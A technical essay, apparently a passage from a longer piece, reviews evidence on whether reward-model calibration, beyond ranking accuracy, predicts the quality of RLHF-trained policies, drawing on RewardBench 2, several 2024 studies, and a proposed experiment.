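RewardBench 2 has one domain, Ties, that tests the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order. Each of its 102 questions, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, has several equally good answers. Part of the Ties score is ordinary accuracy, which requires every correct answer to score above every incorrect one. The other part measures whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones.

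| Reward model | "Red" | "Green" | "Brown" (wrong) | Spread among correct answers | Gap to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Second | 5.0 | 1.6 | 0 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| First, with scores multiplied by five | 10.0 | 8.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |

All three models order the answers identically, but the second fails the test on gaps. Its scores imply, under the Bradley-Terry model, that 97% of people prefer "red" to "green". Malik and colleagues included the test because they want the reward for correctness to outweigh any reward for preferring one correct answer over another. With β = 1, training on the second model's scores would multiply the odds of "red" against "green" by 30, compared with 1.5 for the first model's scores.

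The third model passes even though it is overconfident, predicting an 88% preference for "red". Multiplying all the scores by a constant changes the spread and the gap by the same factor, so the Ties score detects some uneven errors in the size of the gaps but not a uniform error in scale. A developer can correct a uniform error by adjusting β.

### Tests that use only the order

Malik and colleagues tested whether their benchmark predicts how well reward models work in practice. They had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an openly released language model, on seven sets of tasks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. The reward models' average results on these tasks had a correlation of 0.87 with their average benchmark scores.

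The Ties score was a weaker predictor than the scores for most other domains. Malik and colleagues explain that the tasks did not test the skill that Ties measures. A simpler reason to expect this result is that the Ties score depends partly on the size of the gaps, which best-of-N does not use. The weak correlation is therefore not evidence against measuring gaps.

In an earlier study, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (September 2024), Frick, Li and colleagues trained nine policies from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, each with a different reward model. Each reward model scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. The highest-scoring response became the preferred one in a training pair, and a response from a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. The researchers trained the policies on these pairs with DPO, then had Chatbot Arena users compare the policies' answers and vote.

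The users cast 12,190 votes. The best of the nine policies scored 1216 and the worst 1172, a difference that corresponds to a win rate of about 56%. The untrained model scored 1178, so four of the nine reward models produced no measurable improvement.

Frick and colleagues then compared how well different measurements of the reward models predicted these results, and pairwise accuracy on 16,038 comparisons by Chatbot Arena users did best. Their best evaluations reached a correlation of 0.77 with the policies' scores, but with only nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval for such a correlation is about 0.2 to 0.95. The choice of pairs also matters, since scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the results.

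One of the weaker predictors was a Brier score that tests the reward model's confidence about how 20 language models rank against each other, after its judgements of many responses have been combined. This score doesn't measure calibration of the probability that people prefer one response to another, so its weak result isn't direct evidence against that kind of calibration.

Calibration also could not help with this training method, because the DPO pairs depended only on the order of the 16 scores. Frick and colleagues note that a reward model may need different properties for PPO than for DPO.

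The researchers also found that a reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories of prompt predicted the votes slightly better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit any category in which the reward model is weak. If so, a large calibration error in one category could also do more harm than one would expect from its small effect on the average ECE.

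### Calibration error and policy regret

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, did compare ECE with the quality of trained policies. They made ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct by flipping different shares of the training labels. Each model in turn played the part of the true, or "golden", reward, and the other nine served as imperfect proxies for it, which gave 90 pairings. For each pairing, they measured how much of the possible improvement the proxy delivered:

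$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Here J is the average golden reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, π is the policy optimised with the proxy, and $\pi^*$ is the policy optimised with the golden reward under the same settings. A value of 1 means the proxy worked as well as the golden reward, and a negative value means optimising with the proxy made the policy worse.

The researchers then computed several measures of the proxies' errors on a test set with five responses per prompt. The table gives the rank correlation between three of these measures and the policy's outcome.

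| Measure | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| ξ, a correlation coefficient based on ranks | 0.677 | 0.688 |
| Accuracy | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| ECE | 0.173 | 0.063 |

In this experiment, ECE was almost no help in predicting which reward model would produce a better policy. However, calibration had little opportunity to affect the results. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. The researchers also ran PPO with the KL penalty set to zero, and without that penalty, a uniform error in scale may have no effect.

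The ten reward models probably differed mostly by such uniform errors. If a model learns the preference frequencies that remain after 30% of the labels have been flipped, a score difference of 2.197 shrinks by 70% and one of 0.405 by 60%. Shrinking all score differences by a roughly similar factor changes the ECE a good deal but has little effect on a policy trained without a penalty. The result is good evidence that a developer who uses best-of-N or penalty-free PPO shouldn't choose a reward model by its ECE. It is much weaker evidence about training with a fixed penalty, or about reward models whose errors are uneven.

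Accuracy left a lot unexplained too. To see how much it should predict, Wen and colleagues considered a proxy whose score equals the golden reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. The share d of the proxy's apparent improvement that is real then depends only on its accuracy a. They computed the relationship numerically, but it also has a short formula:

$$d = \frac{1 + \cos(2\pi a)}{2}$$

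The share of the apparent gain that is real is 35% at 70% accuracy, 50% at 75%, and 65% at 80%. Even in this simple case, reward models that look similar on a benchmark can therefore differ in this share by almost a factor of two.

The real proxies, whose accuracy was between roughly 70% and 80%, differed in ways the formula can't describe. As best-of-N optimisation went on, one golden reward almost never declined, but another fell noticeably for nearly all the proxies. As with Gao and colleagues' proxies, independent normal noise can't explain such a decline, so these proxies must have made systematic errors on the responses they scored highest.

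How well accuracy predicts the outcome also depends on the test pairs. For PPO, it predicted best when the preferred response came from near the top of the golden ranking and the rejected one from the middle. For best-of-N, the most predictive pairs matched a middling response with a poor one. Wen and colleagues attribute this difference to PPO's stronger optimisation, which leads the policy to produce higher-ranked responses. ECE measured on ordinary pairs could therefore miss errors among such responses.

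### When more accurate reward models train worse policies

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, report that the most accurate reward model is often not the best one to train with. They used PPO to train small T5-family language models to write long answers to factual questions. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness, and for each quality they used reward models trained for different numbers of steps. The completeness models ranged in accuracy from 44% to 70%. On all three qualities, the best policies came from reward models of moderate accuracy.

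Miscalibration could explain part of this. Longer training usually widens a reward model's score differences. Chen and colleagues used PPO settings recommended by earlier work and apparently did not retune the penalty for each reward model, so the penalty may have been too light for the policies trained on the most accurate ones. They did not measure calibration, so this explanation is untested, and they attribute the result to overfitting.

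Reward variance doesn't account for the results either. The scores of the best reward model varied more than those of the most accurate one on relevance and completeness, but less on factuality.

There are also reasons to doubt that the paradox is real. The reward models that judged the policies were 70%, 78% and 71% accurate on the three qualities, hardly better than the most accurate reward models in the test, so the judges' errors may have affected which policies looked best. A test that covers a whole range of accuracies also includes many moderately accurate reward models but only a few highly accurate ones. If results vary by chance from run to run, the best result will probably come from the moderately accurate group. The researchers also note that they used only one dataset and one type of reward model.

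Malik and colleagues found a less dramatic result in their own PPO experiments, where the reward model's accuracy made little difference above a modest level. The experiments used 17 reward models and a KL penalty. The starting policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, averaged 54.1 over nine benchmarks, and DPO training had raised this to 60.3. PPO reached about the same level as DPO with every reward model that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on RewardBench 2, provided that the reward model suited the policy.

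The reward model's origin mattered more. Some of the highest-scoring reward models were built on a different version of Llama from the policy, or were trained only on preference data with different prompts. Policies trained with these did much worse. One possible reason is that these reward models' score gaps are badly wrong on the policy's responses, despite their high benchmark accuracy. The experiments did not measure this.

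The drop persisted when the researchers lowered β from 0.05 to 0.0325. This change has the same effect on the ideal policy as multiplying the scores by about 1.5, so the check rules out only a small scaling error in one direction.

Several of the reward models that worked well with PPO had trained for more than one pass over the data. Extra passes can make a reward model overconfident, so this suggests that moderate overconfidence does little harm. The evidence is weak, though, because nobody measured the overconfidence and the researchers reported the best result over a range of settings.

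### Changing the gaps but not the order

To isolate the effect of calibration, an experiment has to change calibration while holding accuracy constant, which is hard to do with DPO. *Cal-DPO* (2024) adjusts the implicit reward so that its scale is comparable to that of the true reward, and reports substantially better results than ordinary DPO on several benchmarks. But DPO's implicit reward is computed from the policy, so changing the loss changes both the policy and how the reward ranks responses. The improvement therefore can't be attributed to the scale alone.

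With a separate reward model, a developer can change the gaps between scores without changing the order of the responses to each prompt. Three experiments from earlier sections did this, and they show that the size of the gaps affects training. Razin and colleagues found that compressing the gaps slowed training, while the log-sigmoid and quantile rewards did as well as raw scores or better.

None of the three shows that calibrated score gaps are best. If anything, the last two are weak evidence against this, because the log-sigmoid and the quantile both turn a score difference into something other than the log-odds of a preference. But the raw scores may not have been calibrated. An overconfident reward model could benefit from a transformation that shrinks its largest gaps, and correcting those gaps might have helped as much.

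### An experiment that would settle it

The previous section proposed training policies on four versions of one reward. Testing whether calibration *predicts* the quality of the policy takes more versions, with calibration errors of different kinds and sizes. Researchers could begin with a reward model r that they had calibrated on pairs with many annotators each, and then distort it:

$$r_k(x,y) = s_k(x)\, r(x,y), \qquad s_k(x) > 0$$

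In some versions the multiplier $s_k$ would be the same for every prompt, and in others it would vary randomly between prompts. A few more versions could transform the scores with an increasing function, for example to stretch only the gaps between the best responses. Every version would have the same pairwise accuracy.

The researchers would also have to choose the right measure of calibration, because ECE could fail to predict the best policy even if calibration matters a lot. In the earlier example, annotators prefer response A 60% of the time on half the prompts and 90% on the other half.

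| Version | ECE | Log loss | Log loss after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct scores | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All scores multiplied by five | 0.19 | 1.02 | 0.50 |
| Scores multiplied by five only on the 60% prompts | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

By ECE and by ordinary log loss, the second version is the worst, yet it is the only distorted one that adjusting β can repair. Log loss after temperature scaling puts the two distorted versions in the right order, because it leaves out the part of the error that β can absorb. (ECE after temperature scaling would not be safe. The third version then predicts 75% and 76% for the two kinds of prompt, and if both predictions fall in one bin, the ECE is below 0.01.)

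The researchers would train policies with PPO and a KL penalty, tuning β for each version with the same number of trial runs. They should also train a second set with one fixed β for all versions, since developers often reuse settings from an earlier project. In the second set, uniform errors should matter too, and plain ECE might be a useful warning.

People, rather than another reward model, would judge the final policies. Detecting a 54% win rate takes 1,200 votes per comparison, so comparing eleven distorted versions with the undistorted one would take 13,200 votes, about as many as Frick and colleagues collected. Each version would need several training runs, because policies trained on identical scores can also differ in quality.

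If the policies are equally good after tuning, the order of the scores is enough for this kind of training, and developers can keep choosing reward models by accuracy. If the policies get worse as the log loss after temperature scaling rises, reward-model benchmarks should report that loss. A reward model with distorted scores might also produce a better policy than the undistorted one. In that case, calibration would still matter for predicting preferences, but the log-odds of a preference would be the wrong reward to train on.

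A positive result would still apply only to artificial errors. To test whether calibration helps choose among real reward models, researchers would have to train policies with many of them, all built on the same language model as the policy so that differences in the base model don't affect the comparison. Detecting a correlation of 0.5 between calibration and policy quality with 80% probability takes about 29 reward models, and more if researchers also have to correct for differences in accuracy. Frick and colleagues used nine, and the PPO experiments on RewardBench 2 used 17.
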